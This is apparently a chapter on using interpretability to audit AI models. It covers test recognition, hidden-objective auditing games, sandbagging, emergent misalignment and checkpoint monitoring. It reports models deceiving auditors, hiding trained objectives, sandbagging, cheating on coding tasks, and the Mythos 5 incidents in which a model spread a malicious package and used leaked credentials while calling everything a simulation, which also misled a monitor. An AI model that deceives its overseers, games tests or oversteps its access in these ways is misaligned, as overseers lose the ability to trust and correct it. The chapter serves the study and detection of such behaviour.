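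The remaining premise concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that year, often recognised tests. The model wrote to one group of safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for alignment only if it changes what the model does. It seemed to do so in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more in some cases when Anthropic weakened that recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned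 being tested much less often.

The extra misbehaviour suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. A less worrying explanation is that suppressing a feature for suspicious content made the model less cautious about suspicious emails, regardless of whether it recognised a test. Either way, the experiment provided information that was not in the original test scores.

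In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that recognising tests was not the main reason Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than its predecessors. Its behaviour also improved on tests that gave it little context and could easily have come up in real use, so it had no way of knowing they were tests. This argument relies only on behaviour, and it is a good one for the tests it covers.

Later models seem better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Outside evaluators now check for this ability too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They looked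 for sabotage of safety research and checked whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use.

A calculation shows how much recognition could weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has an unwanted aim. A model with that aim misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a model without the aim always behaves well. If the model recognises a share *r* of the tests, its chance of passing any one of them despite the unwanted aim is

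*q* = *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*)

After ten passes, if the results are independent, the chance that it has the unwanted aim is

0.1 × *q*¹⁰ / (0.1 × *q*¹⁰ + 0.9)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of an unwanted aim after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 100% | 10% |

The argument's conclusion holds in full if the model recognises every test, because passing them is then no evidence, but if it recognises only half, ten passes are still strong evidence. Developers can therefore get better evidence by making tests more realistic or by watching what the model does in real use. By inspecting its internal states, they can also estimate how often it recognises a test, or suppress the recognition and run the test again.

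### Olah's and Amodei's hopes for inspection

Chris Olah, who began the research programme on circuits, had broader hopes for interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of conversations with him, lists four ways it could help, in order of importance.

The most important use of interpretability for alignment is auditing. Developers would examine a network before using it and, if it had learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

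The next step is deliberate design, in which engineers would improve models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error. Olah expects this to change attitudes. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but someone who has seen engineers analyse a bridge's structure will notice when nobody has done so.

Developers could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work, although the model might learn only to look as if it reasoned well. Finally, people could use a network as a "microscope" by training it to predict data, studying what it had learned, and acting on that knowledge themselves rather than having the AI system act. Olah thought that such microscopes probably could not compete with AI agents.

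These hopes depend on a guess about larger models. Olah suspected that mid-sized networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly, and that models would become easier to read until they reached roughly human ability. Beyond that point, their concepts might still be clear-cut but unfamiliar to people. If so, inspection would become harder for the systems that people most need to check. Auditing may also fail if the system is trying to deceive the tools.

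In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, centred his case for interpretability on deception. He compared testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He also thought the debate about deceptive AI had become polarised because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so some people found the theoretical arguments compelling and others found them absurd. Examining a model's internals could provide evidence for either side, and Amodei considered it the most likely source of convincing proof of danger.

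The long-term plan is a kind of brain scan that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Amodei wants it to serve as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the students haven't seen, so developers should be very reluctant to train a model on the results. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei would bet heavily that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years, but thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more researchers in the field and supported export controls on chips, partly because a lead over China could give interpretability more time to develop.

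The goal for 2027 now looks very ambitious, because Anthropic's audits failed to warn the company of the behaviour behind several serious incidents in 2026. Amodei wrote in his essay that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Models have since attacked real systems, although this does not by itself show that they sought power.

### The search for a hidden objective

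In 2025 Anthropic played a version of Olah's auditing game with a language model. One group of researchers gave the model a hidden objective, to exploit the biases of reward models, and trained it not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later copied the training procedure for their experiment with Llama.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams' methods included talking to the model, examining its internals and searching its training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Amodei says that some of the successful teams also made good use of interpretability tools.

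The audit shows that people can find a hidden objective that they don't know in advance, but it is weaker evidence about which tools they need. Only four teams took part, and the successful ones could combine several kinds of evidence. The sparse autoencoder in the original audit had also learned its features partly from the invented documents about reward models, so it was unusually well suited to this model. A developer looking for an objective that arose by accident would have no such documents.

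AI agents have since attempted the same task many times, which makes comparisons easier. A single agent with chat, data and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. But the developers had used this task while improving the agents, so the rates may not apply to other models.

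The copy based on Llama shows what reading a model's internal states might add when the model won't reveal a secret. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it on conversations in which an AI interrogator tried to make it confess. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the secret and wrote the first words of the model's reply. Asking the model to write the user's next message, or to continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, didn't reveal the secret either.

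The researchers then used a standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation over all the prompts from one stage of training and examined the 20 strongest features. One was active when the model added needless decimal places, gave a country's population in brackets or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. These habits look unrelated from the outside, so a feature that connects them is a useful clue for an auditor.

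However, the researchers already knew the objective, and the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives the same warning after another blind game, in which some models deliberately performed badly on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. These results are therefore not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

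### Internal readings after real attacks

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems in four incidents during security exercises. Nobody had planted this behavior for investigators to find. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September.

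In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

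Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's view came from behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the surrounding conversation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise signs of a real system but had almost always explained them away or ignored them.

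The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, editing the record to make the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

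These experiments could not show whether Mythos 5 had represented doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic looked for such doubts with natural language autoencoders and the template lens. The autoencoders produce English descriptions of an activation, which can include made-up details. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text.

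The template lens showed slightly raised signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. If the control gives the base rate, about 70% of these signs (8.2 / 11.6) would have appeared without any special doubt about the simulation.

The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called it simulated. For example, when the model wrote about testing a card on a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real page. The researchers excluded cases in which nearby text questioned the simulation, because the tool might have been repeating that text. However, the tool could still have inferred from the page's details that the page was real, even if Mythos 5 had not.

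Anthropic also applied the autoencoders to the answers the model gave when researchers asked whether it might be doing harm. In 103 of the 2,430 answers that denied this (4%), the autoencoders' descriptions consistently suggested that the model was making excuses to continue. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" might describe only the text.

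Another incident allowed a better comparison. An unreleased research model often said it would not attack a real target, then carried on by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans. Signs of excuse-making appeared in 10 of 210 such answers. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. We would expect this difference if the signs tracked something in the model's reasoning, but the evidence comes from only ten answers.

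Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It still trusts the model's chain of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The internal evidence therefore supported a conclusion that rested mainly on other evidence. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and no tool can settle that question.

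The assessment also shows why a model's own account is a poor basis for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the rate rose to about 50%. This change required no access to the model's activations.

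Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated the exercise with a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Such a test may therefore overstate the danger in real use, just as the blackmail test may have understated it.

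### Objections to inspection as a route to safety

Even perfect access to a network's internals would help little if nobody knew what to look for. Critics have raised this problem for years. It applies to the successful audit too, because the four teams knew they were looking for a hidden objective. Developers checking a new model don't know whether it has one. Even if they listed everything the model represents, they would still have to decide which items are dangerous.

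Developers can name some of the things they want to find, such as recognition of a test or an intention to conceal an action. They can also start from strange behaviour, as Anthropic did after the attacks, or look for whatever is unusually active, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama. None of these approaches helps much with an aim that nobody has imagined and that has not yet affected what the model does.

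Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. The weaknesses of current tools support that view, since a model can contain a concept that doesn't appear in any of their readings. Amodei hopes to detect most problems reliably, which requires far more than finding an occasional example.

An unreliable check can still be useful. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal readings miss half, the two together will miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, provided their mistakes are independent, which is difficult to achieve. Mythos 5's reasoning misled both Anthropic's first investigation and one of its monitors, so two checks that rely on the same text may fail together. Activations are a separate source of evidence, although a tool that describes them in English can still be influenced by the text the model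 is writing.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in 2023, arguing against almost every route by which interpretability was supposed to make AI safe. The record on Olah's four hopes partly supports his view. Developers have built agents instead of microscopes, as Olah expected. Making models easier to understand by design has so far taken a lot of computation, and feedback on internal reasoning might teach a model to look good. Auditing has the best record of the four, though mostly at finding problems that researchers planted themselves.

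Interpretability might also speed up AI development by showing engineers how to improve their models. Olah accepted that it probably would but thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. Finding a problem doesn't fix it, and competition may lead companies to release a system they know is flawed. Society might suffer even if every AI system faithfully served its owner, because the owners' interests could conflict with everyone else's. Inspection is therefore unlikely to solve the whole problem, but it can still be useful for the part it addresses.

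The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that much of the work of alignment may be possible by studying behaviour, and the largest comparison of auditing tools so far supports this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with a different extra tool in each set of trials. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

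The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, the model under study continued them as plain text, and the investigator received all the results. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One of these tools, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

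The investigator is partly to blame. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence which the investigator then ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that access to a model's internals will help everyone who has it.

However, the benchmark can't settle the original argument for inspection. All 56 models show their hidden behaviour in some conversations, which is how the researchers confirmed that the training had worked. An investigator who asks enough varied questions therefore has a good chance of seeing it. The argument is strongest for a model whose unwanted aim never affects its behaviour in any test, and a benchmark that relies on visible behaviour to confirm its answers can't include such a model.

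## What inspection reveals about changes during training

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. They have the same layers and accept the same inputs, so an inspection tool that works on one usually works on all of them. In the simplest case, the tool only has to read a weight. Suppose *w* drifted from 1 to 0 while the bank was training its loan model, so the model began by using income and ended by using postcode. Its decisions on past applicants would be the same at every checkpoint, but the saved values of *w* would show when the change happened. The bank could then check what it had altered in the training around that time.

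Large networks are harder to compare across training because a pattern of activation can change its meaning as the weights change. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested whether probes that predict a model's benchmark performance still work later in training. One type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints (guessing scores 0.5). Another type, fitted to early checkpoints of a different model, still scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later ones. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that a reading still means the same thing as training continues.

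One way around the problem is to use the same list of features for every checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that take input from several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint has its own mapping to and from this list. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint indicates how much that checkpoint uses the feature. If the lengths at three successive checkpoints are 0, 0.2 and 1, the model acquired the feature after the first checkpoint and relied on it more at the third than at the second.

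### Seeing problems as they arise

Evan Hubinger argued for studying training in his 2022 essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He uses "inspection transparency" to mean understanding a finished model and "training process transparency" to mean understanding when and why the model's features developed.

Hubinger argues that developers need to observe how training changes a model's internal structure. They may then notice a problem as it arises, change the training and check whether the change helped. Without this feedback, they have to get the structure right on the first attempt, and nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong.

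Hubinger gives a further reason for studying training, which applies to models that deliberately deceive their developers. A capable model might evade inspection with a simple strategy, such as committing itself to behave well until something very strange happens. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to think in ways that fool a lie detector. But a model has to develop such a strategy before it can use it, so developers who understood its training well enough might catch it planning to evade them. He suspects that this may be the only way to check the worst-case properties of a deceptive model.

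Nobody has tools that good, and Hubinger expects them to be extremely hard to build. The argument also assumes that signs of a problem appear inside a model before they appear in its behaviour. If they appear in both at the same checkpoint, ordinary behavioural tests would detect the problem just as early.

### A network that learned to add

The most complete example of internal signs appearing before a change in behavior is a network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

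The network soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on sums outside the training set stayed low, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums suddenly rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By then the network had learned a method that works for any two numbers *a* and *b*:

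1. Turn each number into an angle by multiplying it by *wₖ* = 2π*k*/113, and represent the angle by its sine and cosine. The network did this for five values of *k*, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the two angles with the identities

   cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wₖa*) cos(*wₖb*) − sin(*wₖa*) sin(*wₖb*)

   sin(*wₖ*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wₖa*) cos(*wₖb*) + cos(*wₖa*) sin(*wₖb*)

3. For every possible answer *c*, calculate

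   cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wₖc*) + sin(*wₖ*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wₖc*)

4. Add up the results for the five values of *k* and choose the answer with the highest total.

For the correct answer, the angle in step 3 is zero or a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1 and the total is 5. The network needs several values of *k* because one alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 with *k* = 14 but −0.99 with *k* = 35. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4.

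Nanda and colleagues used this account to define two measures to calculate at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the parts of its output that belong to the trigonometric method. It falls as the method starts to work. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training sums when they remove only the five frequencies (the values of *k*). It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

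| Phase | Epochs | Error on training sums | Error on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore built its method gradually over 8,000 epochs, while tests on unseen sums showed almost no sign of it. The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training. The memorised answers and the trigonometric method both fit the training sums, but the method needs smaller weights. Once the method worked, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never made the jump. Networks given enough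 training sums improved on training and unseen sums together.

The internal measures changed long before the behaviour did, but nobody could have used them as a warning at the time, because calculating them required the five frequencies, which the researchers found by analysing the finished network. The researchers also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Anyone could have seen during training that the total size of the weights was falling, but not that this meant the network was learning trigonometry.

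Later work has also questioned how far one solution replaces another during training. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found that in its small transformers, the circuit was already spread across the network when memorisation was complete, with attention contributing most. Grokking changed how this circuit encoded the numbers and did not switch to a new module.

### Induction heads and stages of learning

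Language models also go through abrupt changes. Hubinger's main example comes from Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found that nearly all transformer language models form induction heads at a particular point in training. These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Developers can date this change without looking inside the model, because it produces a visible bump in the training loss curve, but inspection helps them explain the bump.

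*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) places induction heads in a sequence of five stages in the training of a small language model:

1. The model learns common pairs of tokens.
2. It learns longer patterns, including some with gaps.
3. Previous-token heads begin to form. They copy information about each token to the one after it.
4. Induction heads begin to form.
5. The model changes again, but researchers have not worked out what the main change is.

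The order of the third and fourth stages makes sense because, to find "Dalloway", an induction head needs a record that "Dalloway" came after "Mrs", and a previous-token head provides one. Someone who knew this could treat previous-token heads as an early sign of induction heads. The fifth stage, however, shows that a measure can detect a change that nobody can explain.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had identified these stages using the local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Its advantage over restricted loss is that researchers can estimate it without already knowing the finished mechanism. *Patterning* (2026) describes it as a measure of a solution's complexity. More precisely, it depends on how freely the weights can change without making the model's predictions worse.

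Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of a model with two weights, where changing them by *u* and *v* increases the loss by (*u* + *v*)². Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the changes that increase the loss by less than a small limit ε form a narrow strip. The strip's width is proportional to the square root of ε, so it becomes 10 times narrower if ε becomes 100 times smaller. In general, the volume of acceptable changes shrinks like ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient, so here λ is ½. If the increase were *u*² + *v*² instead, the acceptable changes would form a disc whose area becomes 100 times smaller for the same reduction in ε. λ would then be 1, which is higher because the weights have less freedom to change without raising the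 loss much.

The theory also predicts which of two solutions learning will prefer when both fit the data equally well. For an ideal Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient are roughly

*n*^(λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ is the higher coefficient and λ₂ the lower. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are a million to one. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so this is only a guide, but it suggests why a network might abandon one solution for another that fits no better. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that in small networks the coefficient tracked the start of generalisation and correlated with how severe the grokking was. A measure that tracks the start of a change can help to explain it, but has not thereby predicted it.

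Ji and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 public checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of several kinds in the right order. They first identified the circuit by intervening on the model, without using the theory. The circuit involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Then, at every checkpoint, they measured how much the predictions changed when they disabled each component and how steeply the loss rose when they slightly altered its weights. This steepness largely determines the estimate of the coefficient for small changes.

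From one checkpoint to the next, changes in steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling the same component. Comparing each component's steepness with the median effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. A developer could use the measure to detect that the model was changing, but it would be much less useful for identifying which part had acquired a new function. A related measure tracked individual components far better, but it involves a small intervention, since researchers slightly strengthen or weaken a component's output and record what happens.

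Ji and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of change happened together, not whether one came first, so the study provides no evidence of early warning. The result may also be specific to artificial strings of brackets. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between another estimate of the coefficient and the effect of disabling a component was 0.64 on these strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

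Before training, when the network's weights were still random, a probe on an early layer already explained 86% of the variation in how deeply the brackets were nested. A probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket explained 3% before training and 68% at the end. Someone who probed only the finished model, and not the earlier checkpoints, might have concluded that training had taught it to represent both.

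### Fine-tuning that changes a model's character

For developers, a more urgent use of checkpoints is to find out whether further training has made a model dangerous. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples of insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. When OpenAI later trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, the model included robbing a bank among its suggestions for making money quickly.

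Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and co-authors introduced in 2025, are a way to measure such changes. Researchers record a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as malice or flattery, and when it does not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *d* for the trait. After fine-tuning, they calculate

shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · *d*

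The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and fine-tuning changes the average activation by (1, 2), the shift is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Chen, Arditi and co-authors found that these shifts correlated strongly with how much more the fine-tuned models showed the trait. This correlation shows that the direction is relevant, but a developer with a finished model can also test its behaviour directly. The vectors are more useful for flagging training data that is likely to produce a trait, because researchers can do that before any fine-tuning.

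#### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of the change in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning and ranked the 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased. They then tested the top 1,000 by strengthening each one in the original model and weakening it in misaligned ones. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

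In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on a 44-question test. Misalignment appeared on the test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code in the training data was bad.

This is among the best evidence that an internal measure can detect something with less bad data in the training mixture than a behavioural test needs. However, the researchers compared separate models trained on different mixtures and did not follow one model through training. The test was also quite narrow, since it counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model also scored 0% on the test. On other behavioural tests,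 the model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues say their case was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked the features without using those questions, the toxic persona and three related features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. An auditor could plausibly have found them by reading descriptions of 100 features, but would have had to recognise which ones mattered.

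#### A monitor tested checkpoint by checkpoint

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared internal and behavioural measures over time. They fine-tuned four open models and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. For each model, they had found a direction in its activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and the desire for power. At every checkpoint they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had shifted along each direction. A separate program, fitted to earlier training runs, used the seven shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

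In runs on new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and gave 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 but gave 64 false alarms. Both were much better than the training loss, which missed 102.

But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero steps. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which is a small sign that the monitor might detect some changes earlier than the test does.

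Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly for deciding when to run a full behavioural test. It takes less work than the test because it reads activations from the prompts alone, so the model doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to grade them. The researchers still needed behavioural tests to fit it. The share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose to 68% when they fitted it without the last remaining dataset that made every model misaligned. A version fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model until the researchers refitted it.

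The runs in these experiments used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When the researchers instead trained all the weights and did not refit the monitor, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

#### What behavioural tests can do alone

Frequent behavioural tests can show fairly precisely when a model becomes misaligned during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested a checkpoint every five steps. In the five runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Developers could therefore have stopped training at that checkpoint and kept most of what the models had learned of the task, without access to activations.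 This works only if the tests elicit the misbehaviour, as they did in all five runs.

Some internal measures also miss changes that are visible in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size of the training updates and the similarity of the LoRA weights as models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Neither measure reliably changed when the behaviour did. The activations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The behaviour depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, so there may not have been a stable internal change to find.

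Nghiem and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the difference also arises because detecting that a model has changed is much less informative than measuring a change relevant to the danger. A monitor that used only the overall size of the LoRA weights missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. One that used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 37%, and one that used the seven alignment traits missed under 2%.

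### Before and after post-training

Post-training changes a model much more than these short experiments do. Anthropic compared a finished Claude model with its base model using the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is inclined to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the researchers gave both models a message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and whose pain was gone. The dose was a normal 1,000 mg in one version of the message and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other.

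They applied the lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had finished the message. The post-trained model's list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger dose, and "safe" for the normal dose. The base model's list was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In nine other prompts, users mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. During these messages, words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model.

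The likely explanation is that a base model has to predict what the user will write next, while an assistant only has to prepare its reply. Behavioural tests would probably have missed this difference, because both models gave similar answers. The comparison covers only the beginning and end of post-training, so it doesn't show when the assistant's reactions moved into the user's message or which part of training caused the shift.

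The post-trained model also seemed to monitor itself more. The researchers found out which of two options it preferred, then wrote the opening of its answer so that it chose the other. The word "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens, much more than in the base model. In 88% of cases the model still defended the choice the researchers had made for it, so its answers gave little sign of an objection.

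In another test, the researchers asked both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the thing still appeared in the lens output. The lens also showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. The researchers didn't show that the failure caused these words, so they might be a reaction to the instruction rather than a sign that the model noticed its failure.

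#### Four checkpoints of a model that cheats

Anthropic also had a series of checkpoints from the model in which the lens had shown the words "secretly" and "trick". Researchers had first trained this model on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on real programming tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer programming tasks.

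The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words related to deception in the lens at the start of the answer.

| Checkpoint | Deception words when the answer begins with "I" |
|---|---|
| Comparison model without the documents or practice | Almost none |
| After the documents | Already many |
| After practice on programming tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

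The words were therefore present before the model was rewarded for cheating. A developer who checked at that stage would have had a reason to investigate before reinforcement learning began. But the model had just been trained on documents about cheating at programming, so the lens may have been detecting an association between programming and deception rather than an intention to deceive. The experiment doesn't establish how the same checkpoint would have done on a thorough behavioural test.

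The last checkpoint gives a stronger reason to check internals alongside behaviour. Conversational tests would have suggested that safety training had worked, but the lens still showed signs of deception on programming requests. A behavioural test on longer programming tasks would also have found the problem, so the lens's advantage was giving a signal on ordinary requests.

#### Improvement without a change in the internal signal

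An internal measure can also show that something did not change. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tracked a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A natural explanation would be that it got better at recognising errors in its reasoning.

The researchers used a probe to test whether the model's activations distinguished a correct step from one in which a number was too high by three. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint (guessing scores 0.5), and the differences between checkpoints were smaller than the margin of error. Because the probe might have been too crude to detect a change, the researchers used the same method to tell early checkpoints from late ones. They found a clear difference at the model's output but none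 at the reasoning steps.

The probe makes it less likely that the improvement came from the model getting better at recognizing errors, at least errors of this kind. The test scores alone could not have ruled out that explanation. The probe doesn't identify what did cause the improvement, and the model might represent other errors in a way that the probe cannot detect.

### Tracing behaviour to its cause

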